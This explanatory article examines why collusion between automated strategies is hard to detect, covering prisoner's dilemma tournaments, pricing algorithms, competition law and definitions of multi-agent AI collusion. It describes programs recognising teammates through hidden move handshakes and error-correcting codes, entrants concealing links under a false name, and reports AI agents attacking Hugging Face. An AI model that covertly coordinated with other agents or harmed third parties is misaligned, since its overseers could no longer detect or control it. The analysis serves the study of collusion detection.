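# Why collusion between automated strategies is hard to detect

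## What are automated strategies, and what can an observer see of them?

An automated strategy is a rule, usually a computer program, that chooses the next move in a repeated interaction based on the moves so far. Such programs play games in research tournaments, set prices in online shops and bid in auctions. The rule may be written by a person or learned by an algorithm through trial and error. When two strategies benefit each other and harm somebody else, an observer may suspect collusion, which roughly means that somebody arranged this. The observer often cannot tell from the moves alone whether that suspicion is correct.

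Suppose a tournament organiser pairs two programs for 200 rounds of a game in which each can either help the other or take advantage of it. Both help in every round. A lower-ranked entrant complains that the programs' authors arranged this beforehand, and the organiser has to rule on the complaint from a record of 400 identical moves.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The game in this example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which researchers have used for decades to study how cooperation arises between self-interested players. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and their points depend on both choices. In each cell below, the first number is the score of the player whose moves label the rows.

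| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four values are traditionally called the temptation (T = 5) for defecting against a cooperator, the reward (R = 3) for joint cooperation, the punishment (P = 1) for joint defection, and the sucker's payoff (S = 0) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever S < P < R < T, and the iterated game also requires 2R > T + S. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, describe 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the most common choice in the literature.

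In a single round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when cooperating would have given them 3 each. The extra condition ensures that they also can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other, which would earn them a combined 5 points a round, compared with 6 for steady cooperation.

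Repeating the game changes the players' incentives, because a player can respond to a defection in the next round. Two patterns of play matter most for questions of collusion. In mutual cooperation, both players keep choosing C, and each collects 600 points over 200 rounds. In one-sided defection, one player keeps defecting while the other keeps cooperating, and over the same 200 rounds the defector collects 1,000 points and the cooperator 0.

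The organiser's puzzle has a real counterpart. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited 14 scientists who had studied the game to submit programs, and he ran every pair for 200 rounds. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. Six of the entries each scored exactly 600 points in all fifteen of their matches against one another. Both programs must have cooperated in every round of those matches, because their combined 1,200 points average 6 a round, and only joint cooperation gives a pair that many points.

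Axelrod classed all six programs as "nice", meaning never the first to defect. Two nice programs will cooperate with each other to the end, whether or not their programmers have ever met. If the six programmers had agreed in advance to cooperate, the table could have shown the same fifteen pairs of 600s.

### Strategies, histories and transcripts

A history is the list of both players' moves up to some point in the match. Formally, a strategy is a function that assigns a move to every possible history, including the empty one before the first round. A strategy that randomises assigns a probability of cooperating instead. A strategy must therefore specify a response even to situations that may never come up.

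Four strategies recur throughout the literature. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. A player who defects against grim trigger gains 2 points in that round, scoring 5 instead of 3, but loses at least 2 points in each later round, because the best available score has fallen from 3 to 1. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournament. Grim trigger also competed, entered by James Friedman. The *Overview of past Tournaments*, in the documentation of the Axelrod library, an open-source package for running such contests, lists it as "Grudger". Grudger is one of the six programs with the perfect scores.

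A transcript is the record of the moves played in a match. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a three-round match can unfold in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. These form a tree that splits four ways at every round, and a transcript is a single path from the root to a tip. Off-path behaviour is what a strategy would have done after histories that did not occur.

Three rounds are enough to show how much a single path leaves out. The table gives the three moves of each standard strategy for every way the opponent might play the first two rounds. (The opponent's third move makes no difference, since no reply follows it.)

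| Opponent's first two moves | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | C C C | D D D | C C C | C C C |
| C, D | C C C | D D D | C C D | C C D |
| D, C | C C C | D D D | C D C | C D D |
| D, D | C C C | D D D | C D D | C D D |

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-cooperate all produce the same transcript against an opponent that cooperates throughout. A defection by the opponent reveals always-cooperate, which never retaliates, but may not distinguish the other two. They differ only in the third row, where the opponent defects and then returns to cooperation. Tit-for-tat then cooperates again, while grim trigger keeps defecting. An observer who never sees that sequence cannot tell which of the two is being played.

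The ambiguity goes well beyond four famous strategies. If a program does not randomise, its behaviour over three rounds consists of seven decisions: an opening move, a reply to each of the opponent's two possible first moves, and a reply to each of the four possible pairs of moves the opponent can make in the first two rounds, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible behaviours. A transcript shows three of the seven decisions and leaves four open, so 16 behaviours fit any given transcript. Over 200 rounds there are 2²⁰⁰ − 1 decisions, and a transcript shows only 200 of them.

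### Four kinds of access

The organiser's conclusions depend on what the organiser is allowed to see. A transcript alone gives the least information of the four kinds of access worth comparing, but it still gives more than a table of results. In Axelrod's tournament, the entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi scored 600 against tit-for-tat, which scored 595. Those totals fit a match with 198 rounds of cooperation, a defection by the Tideman and Chieruzzi program in round 199 and joint defection in round 200. They also fit a match in which that program defected three times at scattered points, the last in the final round, and tit-for-tat answered the first two defections. A transcript would show which of these matches was played.

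An observer with a transcript can rule out strategies, and with luck only a few plausible ones remain. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had human subjects in a laboratory reveal their strategies, then checked whether statistical methods could recover those strategies from the round-by-round choices. The methods did fairly well, "but only under certain conditions". It must have helped that most of the subjects chose one of three simple rules: always-defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Programmers need not keep to such simple rules, and Glynatsi and colleagues had 195 strategies to draw on for their comparison.

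In the laboratory study *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, subjects tried to work out strategies from records of play. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes. If organisers share this habit, they will tend to see a threat behind a long run of cooperation, even though always-cooperate would explain it just as well. Noise makes strategies even harder to infer, because some tournaments flip each move with a small probability, so a D in the transcript may be a flipped C.

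An observer can learn more by querying a strategy than by only watching it play. A black box is a strategy that one can observe or query but whose code one cannot read. With a copy of the program, the organiser can play against it and choose the opponent's moves, which reaches branches of the tree that the real match never did. In a three-round match, four trial runs, one for each row of the table above, show every move that a program that does not randomise would make. For 200 rounds, the same check would take 2¹⁹⁹ runs, a 60-digit number, so in practice the organiser has to guess which branches to test.

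Testing also assumes that the program starts every run in the same state, which is not always true. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the programs from the larger contest that followed Axelrod's first. They found that one program, Danny Champion's entry, never set a starting value for one of its internal counters. The counter could keep its value from one match to the next, so the program's replies could depend on earlier matches against other opponents. A tester who ran the program twice with identical moves might have got different replies and would have had trouble guessing why.

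The source code exposed the fault. Each program in that tournament is a Fortran function that receives six numbers: the opponent's last move, the turn, both players' scores so far, a random number and the program's own last move. It returns 0 for cooperation or 1 for defection. In tit-for-tat, a single working line sets the output equal to the opponent's last move. Anyone who reads that line knows the program's reply everywhere in the tree except at the opening move, however long the match. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation because the surrounding tournament software supplies cooperation as the opponent's imaginary move before round one. A reader of the function therefore also needs to know what inputs the software gives it.

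Anyone with a program's code can generate as many transcripts as they like, but they cannot recover the code from transcripts. Knight and colleagues replayed the second tournament 25,000 times and found that tit-for-tat came first in about 63 per cent of the runs. Nobody can do this for the first tournament, because its code is lost and only Axelrod's published report survives. We know the off-path behaviour of the six programs with perfect scores only where someone described it.

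Even with the complete code, an organiser may be unable to determine whether two programs are colluding. Two designers who agree to enter tit-for-tat submit the same program as two who chose it independently. To distinguish the cases, the organiser needs evidence about the designers, such as their letters and e-mails, the terms on which they entered, and what they admit or deny. Such evidence bears directly on intent, but people can forge it. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich recount how they entered a program in a 2004 tournament under the name of an invented Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu. They sent it from a free mail account in Romania and put typing errors and bad grammar into the message to make it look authentic. The program was there to cooperate with others they had entered under their own names, and the organisers apparently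 noticed nothing. In the same chapter, they swear on their honour that a different program of theirs had no hidden partners. A reviewer told them the oath was unnecessary, but they kept it because they thought a chapter so full of hidden collusion might leave readers unsure whether to believe them.

Learning algorithms weaken this last kind of evidence. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares human players in the repeated dilemma with reinforcement-learning algorithms, which adjust their choices towards those that have led to higher rewards. The designer of such an algorithm chooses the learning procedure and the reward, but may not know which strategy the algorithm will learn. E-mails about the project can therefore be honest without containing any explanation of why two copies ended up cooperating.

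### Prices in place of moves

The same structure appears when sellers set prices again and again. Suppose two shops sell an identical item that costs each of them 10. Ten customers come every day. Each morning each shop posts a price of either 15 or 13 without knowing what the other will post; the customers all buy from the cheaper shop and divide evenly if the prices match. The daily profits are these:

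| | Other posts 15 | Other posts 13 |
|---|---|---|
| **Post 15** | 25, 25 | 0, 30 |
| **Post 13** | 30, 0 | 15, 15 |

The payoffs are T = 30, R = 25, P = 15 and S = 0, in the same order as the 5, 3, 1 and 0 of the tournaments, and 2R = 50 exceeds T + S = 30. The high price corresponds to cooperation and the low price to defection. The parallel holds only if undercutting is profitable, which in this simple market requires the profit per item at the low price to be more than half the profit at the high one (here 3 against 5). On any single day, each shop does better at 13 whatever the other posts. A price of 15 is therefore supracompetitive, meaning above the price that competing firms would set in a single period.

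The standard strategies also apply here. Tit-for-tat starts at 15 and then posts whatever the rival posted the day before. Grim trigger posts 15 until the rival drops to 13, then posts 13 every day after that. If both shops post 15 for 200 days, an outsider, like the organiser, cannot tell which strategy a shop is using. Both strategies fit the record, and so does always posting 15.

The outsider knows less than the organiser, who wrote the payoff table. An outsider watching two shops sees a price of 15 but has to find out separately what the item costs the shops and how many customers would leave at a higher price. If the item cost 14 instead of 10, 15 might be the lowest price the shops could charge, and the same transcript would be a record of hard competition.

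The most important difference, though, is who bears the cost of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the two players have a stake in a match, and cooperation gives them the largest joint total, which is why so much of the literature treats it as the good outcome. (In a tournament the other entrants may lose rank, but they are players too and can respond in their own matches.) The shops' table leaves out the buyers, who have no move with which to retaliate. When both shops post 15, the ten customers pay a total of 150 a day, and when either shop posts 13, they pay 130. The extra 20 is what the two shops together gain by not competing, or 4,000 over 200 days. If the higher price also drove some customers away, the buyers would lose more than the sellers gained.

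## How did colluding programs work in the 2004 and 2005 prisoner's dilemma tournaments?

In 2004 and 2005, several researchers entered groups of programs in iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments and used most of the programs in each group to raise one member's ranking, to the disadvantage of the other entrants. Some of the designers later explained how their programs worked, and one pair published code, so we know which programs were colluding with each other and can compare that with what an organiser would have seen.

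Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised the tournaments. According to their book, *The Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, they held the first in July 2004 and the second in April 2005 to celebrate about twenty years since Axelrod published the book about his own contests. They kept the usual payoffs, and every program again played every other. But they added leagues with noise, and they let researchers enter more than one program.

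The idea of a helpful group predates these tournaments. Slany and Kienreich report that Slany had entered one in a competition in 1988. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, credit Delahaye and Mathieu, who described "master" and "slave" programs in the 1990s. The slaves defected for 50 rounds and then always cooperated. Players in that version of the game could leave a match early, and most left during the defections, so usually only the master stayed long enough to benefit from the cooperation.

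### The Godfather and the Hitmen

Slany and Kienreich's main group, CosaNostra, consisted of one program called the Godfather and 10 to 20 copies of another called the Hitman. When the two met, the Hitman cooperated while the Godfather defected, so the Godfather got 5 points a round and the Hitman got 0. The Hitman defected against everyone else, which limited a sensible opponent to about 1 point a round. The Godfather played outsiders with OmegaTitForTat, a version of tit-for-tat that cooperated to break cycles of retaliation and stopped cooperating with opponents whose moves looked random.

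The programs can communicate only through their moves, so they need a handshake, a sequence of moves by which members of a group recognise one another. In round 1 the Godfather cooperates and the Hitman defects. In rounds 2 and 3 the Hitman cooperates, and the Godfather plays two moves, chosen at random, that set the length of the next interval. CC means 8 rounds, DC 15, CD 19 and DD 26. The Godfather then defects until three rounds of the interval remain, and the two programs use those three rounds for another handshake. If the Godfather happens to choose CC and then DC, the match runs like this:

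| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4–8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12–23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Godfather** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C |
| **Hitman** | D | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D |

The Godfather would score 15 points from three rounds of plain exploitation. With each handshake, it scores only 6 to 10 points, depending on the two coded moves, which is 5 to 9 points less. Over 200 rounds, it still averages a little over 900 points out of a possible 1,000.

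Slany and Kienreich repeated the handshake, despite the points lost each time, because an outsider might pass a single handshake by luck and "take over" a Hitman. In their published code, grim trigger is one such outsider. It cooperates in round 1, but the Hitman defects, so grim trigger defects from then on. The Hitman treats the defections in rounds 2 and 3 as the code for 26 rounds. The later defections match a Godfather's play, so the Hitman cooperates from round 2 to round 26 and grim trigger scores 5 points in each of those rounds. In round 27, a Godfather would cooperate to begin the next handshake, but grim trigger defects, so the Hitman defects for the rest of the match. Without the second handshake, grim trigger could have kept exploiting the Hitman to the end.

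Varying the interval between handshakes made them harder for an outsider to pass by chance. The outsider had to cooperate in exactly the rounds that its own earlier moves happened to indicate. If the handshake had come every ten rounds, a random program that cooperates one time in ten could have cooperated in the right rounds for a while.

The Godfather also checks that its partner is a Hitman. If the partner makes a wrong move, the Godfather switches to OmegaTitForTat, but in the published code it defects once first. Against an opponent that opens with cooperation, that defection comes in round 2, and grim trigger responds by defecting for the rest of the match.

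### The scores without noise

Three programs from a team at the University of Southampton took the top places in the 2004 noise-free league, which had 223 entries, with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. Grim trigger, a standard strategy that the organisers had included, came fourth with 100,611 and was the best program outside any group. OmegaTitForTat, which Slany and Kienreich had also entered on its own, came fifth with 100,604. Grim trigger had played 0.92 per cent more rounds, and Slany and Kienreich calculate that OmegaTitForTat would have outscored it if both had played the same number. CosaNostra's Godfather came sixth with 96,291. Its stray defection in round 2 may be one reason it finished behind OmegaTitForTat despite having helpers.

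Southampton had far more programs. Rogers and colleagues say they entered four teams of 28, or 112 programs, just over half the field. Grossman (2004) reported 60 in a Wired article, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, but Slany and Kienreich also counted 112 in the results. Nick Jennings, one of the Southampton team's leaders, told Grossman that they had entered far too many and would have won with around 20.

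Slany and Kienreich hoped to outnumber everybody by submitting a second group, EmperorAndHisClones, with 11,110 individually numbered clones, but the organisers admitted only one of the clones. They estimate that another 100 clones would have given the Godfather 196,291 points against 137,057 for the best Southampton program, a lead of 43 per cent. That estimate leaves out the points lost in handshakes, which would have cut the lead to about 37 per cent. They also claim a margin of 800 per cent with 10,000 extra clones, but their table gives the Godfather slightly less than five times Southampton's score.

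The organisers limited each institution to 20 programs in 2005. The Godfather won the noise-free league of 192 entries, and Slany and Kienreich count 20 Hitmen supporting it. Other entrants had also learned from 2004, and representatives of different groups took three of the top four places.

### Recognition under noise

Noise is a serious problem for CosaNostra because a single flipped move can permanently stop its programs from recognising each other. If noise flips one move in ten, two programs have only a 12 per cent chance of getting through their first ten rounds without an error. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau (2006) analysed the noisy league of 2005, in which they had competed. They found that the Godfather exploited its own Hitmen in only 10 per cent of their rounds together, while both sides defected in 77 per cent.

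The Southampton team built its programs to cope with noise. Each program opens every match with a fixed sequence of moves, its code word, and compares the opponent's opening moves with the team's code words. The leader has one code word and the ordinary members share another. Two members that recognise each other cooperate for the rest of the match. A member that recognises the leader also cooperates, and the leader defects against it. Members defect against all outsiders, while the leader cooperates with outsiders twice and then plays tit-for-tat.

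The separate code words protect the members from exploitation. A rival might learn the members' code word by meeting many of them, but it meets the leader in only one match, so it has little chance of learning the sequence that makes members give way. After a supposed fellow member gives the code word, members keep checking its moves and defect if it starts defecting more often than noise would explain.

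The length of the code word is a compromise. A long one uses up rounds, but an outsider is more likely to play a short one by accident. For an outsider that moves at random, the chance of matching one of two code words of length L is 2/2^L, which is one in four for three moves and one in 64 for seven. Without noise, about seven moves worked best in the team's trials. With noise, both programs also have to play their whole code word without a flipped move. If each move flips with probability γ, the chance that they recognise each other is

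(1 − γ)^(2L).

At γ = 0.1, that is 53 per cent for three moves and 23 per cent for seven.

Rogers and colleagues solved this with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send messages over unreliable channels. Such a code lengthens each message so that any two valid sequences differ in several places. After a few flips, the received sequence is still closer to the right one than to any other. In 2004 the team used a Hamming code, which turns 4 bits into 7 moves and corrects one error. This raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72 per cent. In 2005 they used a BCH code, which turns 5 bits into 15 moves and corrects three errors, and the chance rose to 89 per cent.

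*Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the work, explains how the team chose its code words. They wanted sequences as unlike a rival's opening as possible, because noise could otherwise turn an outsider's moves into a code word, and they tested the candidates against 18 standard strategies. This makes the handshake more reliable but also easier to spot. An organiser who compared the 2005 transcripts would have found a set of programs opening with the same 15 moves, apart from some noise, whatever their opponents did.

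The codes worked in the noisy league of 2005, which had 165 entries. The Southampton leader exploited its helpers in 64 per cent of their rounds and won with an average of 433.8 points per match. The leader of another group, entered by Jia-wei Li, scored 414.1. Au and Nau's own program scored 408.0, the most of any independent entry, and they calculate that it would have won if each group had been limited to ten programs. They also show that the groups reduced cooperation in the league. Both players cooperated in 13 per cent of rounds over the whole league, compared with 31 per cent among programs outside these groups.

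Noise also made the helpers harder to pick out by their scores. After the noise-free league of 2004, Grossman described "a load of utter failures at the bottom of the table", which had sacrificed their own scores for the Southampton leaders. Noise stops ordinary programs from sustaining cooperation, but team members keep cooperating with one another. When Rogers and colleagues ran a leader and four members against their 18 standard strategies, the members averaged about 2.29 points a round and the best outsider 2.22. The helpers did less well in the real league. Based on Au and Nau's figures, the Southampton helpers averaged about 377 points per match, compared with 388 for tit-for-tat, but a score that close to tit-for-tat's would hardly look suspicious.

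Removing weak programs didn't stop colluding teams from winning either. Rogers and colleagues tried a format that repeatedly drops the program with the lowest total score, which should eliminate a leader's helpers. In the noisy game, a team of three or more programs still won all 500 trials.

### What a group gains

The advantage of having helpers is easy to calculate. Suppose that a tournament has 200 entrants, that each also plays a copy of itself, and that every match between good programs settles into mutual cooperation. A good independent player then earns 3 points a round in each of its 200 matches. Adding up one round from every match gives 3 × 200 = 600. A favoured member with 20 helpers earns 5 from each helper and 3 from everyone else:

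3 × 180 + 5 × 20 = 640.

If the helpers also defect against outsiders, an outsider that defects in return gets 1 point from each of them, and its total drops to 3 × 180 + 1 × 20 = 560. The favoured member still has 640, so its lead doubles from 40 to 80.

Slany and Kienreich use this kind of calculation to compare four types of group. In a democracy, the members are equals and cooperate with one another. In an empire, they also let one member, the emperor, exploit them. Either can be at peace, when members use a good independent strategy against outsiders, or at war, when members always defect against them. The emperor plays well against outsiders in both cases. The table gives the totals for a democracy of 20 members and for an emperor with 20 subjects, in a field of 200. The totals leave out the points lost during handshakes.

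| Type of group | Emperor | Each ordinary member | Good outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Democracy at peace** | – | 600 | 600 |
| **Democracy at war** | – | 240 | 560 |
| **Empire at peace** | 640 | 597 | 600 |
| **Empire at war** | 640 | 239 | 560 |

A democracy gains nothing if its members cooperate with outsiders, because good programs would have cooperated anyway. If its members defect against outsiders, it does badly unless it makes up more than half the field. With 101 members in a field of 200, each member would earn 402 points and each outsider 398.

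CosaNostra comes closest to the model of an empire at war, but it was harsher because its Hitmen also fought each other. When two Hitmen met, both opened with a defection, so each treated the other as an outsider and defected until the end of the game.

Helpers can also make up for a weak leader. If the leader averages 2.5 points against outsiders and the best independent player averages 3, the leader needs 41 helpers to win if they don't attack outsiders, and 23 if they do. This explains how Southampton could win with a leader that played tit-for-tat by default, even though several of the 18 test strategies beat tit-for-tat in the team's own trials.

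CITP's *Tit for Tat*, an October 2004 post on the blog of a technology policy centre at Princeton, questioned Southampton's win because the average Southampton program apparently scored less than tit-for-tat. A team that cared about its total score would therefore have done better to enter only tit-for-tat programs. The table above supports this objection, since members of the empire at war average about 258 points each, against 600 for a democracy at peace. Sacrificing total score makes sense only if first place matters more, but the tournament did reward first place.

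### Hidden members and the rules

Most of these groups were not hard to identify. Their programs often had matching names, such as CosaNostra Hitman, and came from the same entrant. The University of Southampton even advertised the method in its announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), which quotes Jennings as saying that the team had found a way for agents to "recognise and collude with one another despite the noise".

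Slany and Kienreich's StealthCollusion group was meant to be harder to detect. They submitted its two programs, LORD and PEON, under the name of an invented student, Constantin Ionescu. The programs were variants of the CosaNostra members and cooperated with that group, though not perfectly. In 2004 "Ionescu" asked the organisers to enter as many copies of PEON as possible, which might have made them suspicious, and they admitted one. LORD came fifth in the noise-free league of 2005.

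Slany and Kienreich are our only source for the claim that the deception went unnoticed in both years, and the claim helps their argument that such groups are very hard to detect. But the episode shows how much organisers normally rely on entrants' names. Without the common name, the organisers would have had to find the link between LORD and the Hitmen from their moves.

Whether the collusion was cheating depends partly on the rules. Slany and Kienreich say that the call for entries explicitly allowed cooperating strategies, and that Kendall encouraged them in a May 2004 e-mail to expect that large groups could play. Kendall told Grossman that the rules did not exclude Southampton's method and that he thought preventing collusion between entrants would be impossible. On that reading, proof that the Southampton programs colluded would not show that they broke the rules.

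Entering programs under an invented student's name is harder to defend. The 2004 tournament had no fixed limit on entries, so the false name mainly concealed who had written the programs. In 2005, when the limit was 20, the group could also use it to enter helpers beyond its allowance. The organisers ran a separate league that year for single entries, which was meant to keep groups out. Slany and Kienreich came second in it and for a time suspected the winner of having hidden helpers, but they were most likely wrong.

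## What counts as collusion, and why do the definitions disagree?

The Southampton programs helped one another to win, but whether that makes them colluders depends on the definition. Definitions disagree because people wrote them for different purposes. Competition lawyers have to decide which firms to punish, so they ask how the firms came to act as they did. Economists mostly want to explain why prices stay high, while researchers who study groups of AI programs tend to start from the harm the programs cause.

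### Agreement and parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade, but does not mention collusion. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, explains that lawyers mostly read this as a ban on agreements to limit competition. The Supreme Court has described such an agreement as "a meeting of minds in an unlawful arrangement" and, in a later case, as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

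Parallel conduct, in which firms charge the same price or move their prices together, does not by itself amount to an agreement. According to Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007), the language of two Supreme Court decisions in the 1930s and 1940s implied that parallel conduct alone could sometimes prove a conspiracy. In 1954 the Court pulled back from this, holding that firms do not break the law merely by acting alike, even if each knows how the others are likely to respond.

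The Court returned to the subject in *Bell v Twombly US 2007*. Consumers had accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories, largely because the companies had stayed out. The trial court wanted further facts tending to exclude independent, self-interested conduct. The Supreme Court sided with the trial court and asked for "a context that raises a suggestion of a preceding agreement", as quoted in Mondaq's *Court Rejects Traditional "No Set of Facts" Formulation of Conley v. Gibson*.

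Judges have given a practical reason for this rule. Suppose each of the two shops in the earlier example posts 15 because it expects the other to match any cut. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1988 that such pricing is not desirable, but that it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it. A court would have to order each shop to set its price without considering how the other might react, and no sensible shopkeeper could obey. Another appeals judge, Richard Posner, pointed out that the Sherman Act forbids sellers to agree not to compete but does not require them to compete.

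European law covers somewhat more. Article 85 of the European treaty, now Article 101, prohibits agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but never conclude an agreement. The Court of Justice explained how to recognise a concerted practice in its 1993 Wood Pulp judgment. The blog post *EU competition law* (2013) describes a mechanical test the European Commission had proposed, which would in principle treat two producers as having colluded if they charged the same price for the same product in the same region and quarter.

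The Court rejected that test. According to the text of the judgment on Lexploria, a legal database, each firm must decide its own policy independently, but parallel conduct proves concertation only if there is no other plausible explanation. Firms may still adapt intelligently to what their competitors do and to what they expect them to do. The Commission's test required only a list of prices, while the Court's also requires considering what else might have produced them. For the two shops, the fear of being undercut is an obvious candidate.

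### Punishment schemes and high prices

Economists instead ask why neither shop undercuts the other when both post 15, since either could earn 30 instead of 25 by dropping to 13 for a day. The economist Joseph Harrington includes an answer in his definition of collusion, which *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) quotes. Under his definition, firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing from that outcome.

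By this definition, two shops that play grim trigger are colluding, but two shops that charge 15 every day whatever happens are not, even though their customers pay the same price. The two pairs differ only in how each shop would respond to a price cut, which nobody can observe until one of the shops cuts its price.

Retaliation can be hard to recognise. If one shop drops to 13, the other earns 15 a day by matching the cut and nothing by staying at 15, so any competitor would match. Dorner doubts that matching the cut counts as punishment, and regards only costly punishment as strong evidence of an attempt to collude. Suppose the shops could also post 11. A shop that answered 13 with 11 would sell to all ten customers at a profit of 1 each and earn 10, 5 less than it would get by matching. It would give up money today, presumably to influence its rival's prices later.

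This clue is never available in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, so retaliation requires no sacrifice in that round. Dorner also accepts that cheap punishment is sometimes enough to sustain tacit collusion. For those cases, he suggests looking for firms that keep their prices high when a cut would obviously be profitable.

Some economists and computer scientists define collusion by price alone, or nearly so. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) uses the term "algorithmic collusion" when learning algorithms arrive at prices above the one-period equilibrium without being programmed to. The one-period equilibrium is the set of prices at which no firm could earn more in that period by changing its own price. A researcher can calculate it in a simulation, where the costs and demand are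 known, but a regulator studying a real market usually doesn't know either.

A price far above cost may still be competitive. In an example from *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 offer goods that are imperfect substitutes. If they competed, they would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. If they colluded, they could charge about 0.60 and 0.66. The first seller can therefore charge about five times its cost without colluding, and an observer who was slightly wrong about demand could easily misjudge which prices are collusive.

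The price and the punishment scheme can also come apart. Cho and Williams built a model in which two firms repeatedly reach the price that a cartel would choose, although they do not communicate, have no agreement, care only about current profit and cannot carry out a punishment. Their demand formula, with some convenient numbers, shows how this works. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells

12 − 2p + r

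units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If each firm treats the other's price as fixed, they settle at 4 and earn 32 each. At a price of 6 they would earn 36 each, the most they can make together. But a firm whose rival charges 6 does best by charging 4.5, which earns it 40.5, so competing firms do not stay at 6.

Suppose a firm comes to believe that its rival matches every price change exactly. It expects r to equal p, so it expects a profit of p(12 − p), which is highest at 6. If both firms believe this, both will charge the cartel price of 6 without intending to cooperate.

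In the model, the firms form the belief by accident. Each estimates from past prices how its rival responds. Small, independent random shocks keep nudging each firm's price, and occasionally they push both prices the same way several times in a row. The firms conclude that they follow each other and raise their prices, and the parallel rise seems to confirm the conclusion. Near the cartel price, this reinforcement stops, and the shocks pull the prices apart and back down to the competitive level. An outsider would see a period of high prices followed by a round of undercutting, much as if a cartel had broken up in a price war. Cho and Williams conclude that high prices are not evidence of collusion without something more, such as information about the algorithms.

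### Harm to others

Competition lawyers and economists can assume that colluders are firms seeking profits. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs act in a shared environment, wanted a definition that would apply beyond markets. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) proposed one for partially observable stochastic games, in which each player sees only part of the situation and chance may affect what happens next.

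*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Foxabbott and colleagues defined collusion. They began with three usual ingredients: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the group at someone else's expense. They dropped the secret agreement because collusion does the same damage in the open, and the intention because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

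That leaves the benefit and the victim. Let π and π′ be two ways in which all the players might behave, and let U be a player's expected payoff. Moving from π to π′ is weakly collusive for a group of at least two colluders, against at least one victim, if

U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and U(π′) < U(π) for every victim.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both equilibria, meaning that no player could gain by changing only its own strategy.

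To apply this to the shops, we have to count the buyers as players. Let π be both shops posting 13 every day, and π′ be both playing grim trigger. Moving from π to π′ is at least weakly collusive, because each shop earns 25 a day instead of 15 and the buyers pay 150 instead of 130. It is strongly collusive if the shops care enough about future profits and do not expect a last day, because then neither gains by undercutting. If both shops simply posted 15 every day, the move would only be weakly collusive, since either could profit by cutting its price. In this example, the strong version comes close to Harrington's definition, because the threat of punishment makes the high price an equilibrium.

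Under the same definition, CosaNostra oddly does not count as collusion. The Godfather gains points from the arrangement but the Hitmen lose them, so only one member benefits. If two Godfathers had shared the Hitmen, they would have counted as colluders and the Hitmen as victims. To count CosaNostra as collusion, as most people would, we have to assume that a Hitman benefits when its Godfather wins. That assumption comes from knowing what the designers wanted, and the definition was supposed to avoid relying on intentions.

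Rose and colleagues object more generally that applying the definition requires knowing each player's payoffs, and it isn't clear that language models have consistent preferences at all. They mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the agents was worse off, and it is hard to say whether any was better off, but the harm to Hugging Face was what mattered.

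Rose and colleagues therefore let whoever runs the system decide which actions are harmful. Under their definition, two or more agents collude if they have communicated and the communication leads all of them to take a harmful action. Ideally, the definition would also require that an agent would not have taken the action if a message had been removed. They drop this condition in practice because a monitor cannot always rerun events.

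Rerunning the programs in a tournament would do little to help the organiser identify collusion. Rose and colleagues count watching another agent's past actions as communication, so any two programs that respond to each other's moves in an iterated prisoner's dilemma communicate. The causal condition is also easy to meet. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 50 because its opponent cooperated in round 49, and it would defect if that one move were changed. In both an ordinary exchange of favours and a handshake, one program's moves cause the other's later moves. Whether either counts as collusion therefore depends on which moves the organiser has labelled harmful.

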